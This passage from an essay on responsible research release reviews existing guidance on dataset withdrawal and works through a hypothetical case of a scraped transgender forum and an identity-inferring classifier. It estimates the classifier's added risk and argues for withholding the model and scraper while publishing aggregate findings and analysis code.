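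Partnership on AI thinks a short statement citing someone else's discussion of the risks may be enough for a minor advance. That saves effort, but several minor advances can add up to a much more dangerous tool, as happened with classifiers of Indian names. None of its six recommendations helps a team decide whether to publish a model, offer it only through an interface or keep it private, and Partnership on AI leaves sorting research by risk level to future work.

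Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues (2022) give more attention to the period after release in *CrowdWorkSheets*. They ask whether a team will track or limit how people use its dataset, and whether people can withdraw their data later. Their questions concern the workers who label data, but a team could easily ask them about the people described in the data too. Forum users, for example, could withdraw their data only if they knew the dataset existed.

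Data repositories need their own rules because they may discover a danger after the authors have moved on to other work. Guidance for repositories recommends taking dangerous files down, telling other sites that hold copies, and leaving a page that shows only that a record once existed. It advises against explaining the risk, since an explanation could send people looking for old copies. This conflicts with Luccioni and colleagues' proposal that every withdrawal notice should give reasons. For data that could expose people, the repository should probably keep the public page vague, but give known recipients a full explanation and ask them to delete their copies. The guidance mentions datasets that may marginalise a group, but it does not explain how to weigh that harm, and it barely covers trained models.

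### A worked case: 4,000 forum users

Suppose a university team has copied 60,000 posts by 4,000 people from a public forum for transgender people. The team wants to know how often doctors turn transgender people away. It has also used the posts to train a classifier that guesses whether a writer on another website is transgender, hoping to find more patients. The team did not ask the users for consent. Some hide their identity from their families, and some live in countries where the police arrest transgender people.

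The team estimates the uplift by imagining a general forum with 100,000 users, 1,000 of them transgender. It compares its classifier with the best model anyone can download, setting a strict cut-off for each so that it wrongly flags one in every thousand users who are not transgender.

| | Transgender users found | Others wrongly flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public model | 100 | 99 | 50% |
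| Team's classifier | 300 | 99 | 75% |

The classifier would expose 200 more people on this forum alone, and each of them could face violence, arrest or the loss of their home.

The team also talks to the forum's moderators and to a charity that runs a health advice line. They cannot consent for 4,000 people, but the team learns from them that harassers already copy forum posts to other sites and that parents search for phrases that sound like their children. The moderators and the charity want the findings about doctors published but oppose releasing the classifier.

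The findings depend on how the team interpreted people's posts, so outsiders should be able to check those interpretations. But the posts are still online, and anyone with a copy could search for a sentence and find the account. Neither removing usernames nor requiring a promise not to search would prevent this. The team should let approved researchers read the posts only in a secure research environment, with a check on everything that leaves it. The team should also delete the usernames and keep no list linking them to the posts, because a court could demand one. The university's archive should run the environment, since the doctoral student who collected the posts will leave. The archive should also agree on a date for deleting the posts.

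The team should not release the classifier. The team's main finding does not depend on it, so other researchers lose little without it. Offering access through an interface would be a poor compromise, because every answer could expose someone and a user could train a copy on the answers, as Dasanaike did with Gemini's labels for names. If anyone doubts the classifier's accuracy, an independent auditor can test it inside the secure environment. The team should also leave the most revealing words and phrases out of its paper, and privately warn the moderators about what a writing style can disclose.

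**Code.** The team should publish its ordinary code for cleaning text and calculating rates, with a few invented posts to run it on. This code gives a hostile user nothing new, and other researchers may find mistakes in it. The team should withhold the program that copied the forum and the code that trained the classifier.

**The findings** could help patients and their advocates show that doctors are refusing care. The team should publish national totals and a breakdown by type of doctor. It should paraphrase quotations, avoid numbering the speakers, and publish no figures for individual towns. Some readers will use any finding about transgender people against them, but withholding the findings would protect the doctors who turn patients away.

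All four decisions depend on facts that could change.

| Release | Fact that would reverse the decision | What the team should do then |
|---|---|---|
| Posts: secure environment only | Nobody will pay to run the environment safely | Have an independent reviewer check the labels, then delete the posts |
| Posts: no open release | Some users ask to publish their own accounts, understand the risks and edit out identifying details | Publish those accounts and no others |
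| Classifier: withhold | Public models become equally accurate and cheap, and health researchers show that they need this one | Release it, because secrecy would protect hardly anyone |
| Code: publish the analysis | The analysis relies on instructions that make a public chatbot as accurate as the classifier | Keep those instructions in the secure environment |
| Findings: publish | The breakdown reveals which doctors still provide treatment that a government has banned | Publish only the national total |

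The uplift estimate will probably go out of date before anything else, so the archive should repeat the comparison every year. If the team is unsure, it should choose the narrower release, because it can widen access later but cannot take back a download. A narrower release may make patients wait longer for other researchers to confirm the findings, so the team should set a date for reconsidering each restriction and name the person who will do it.
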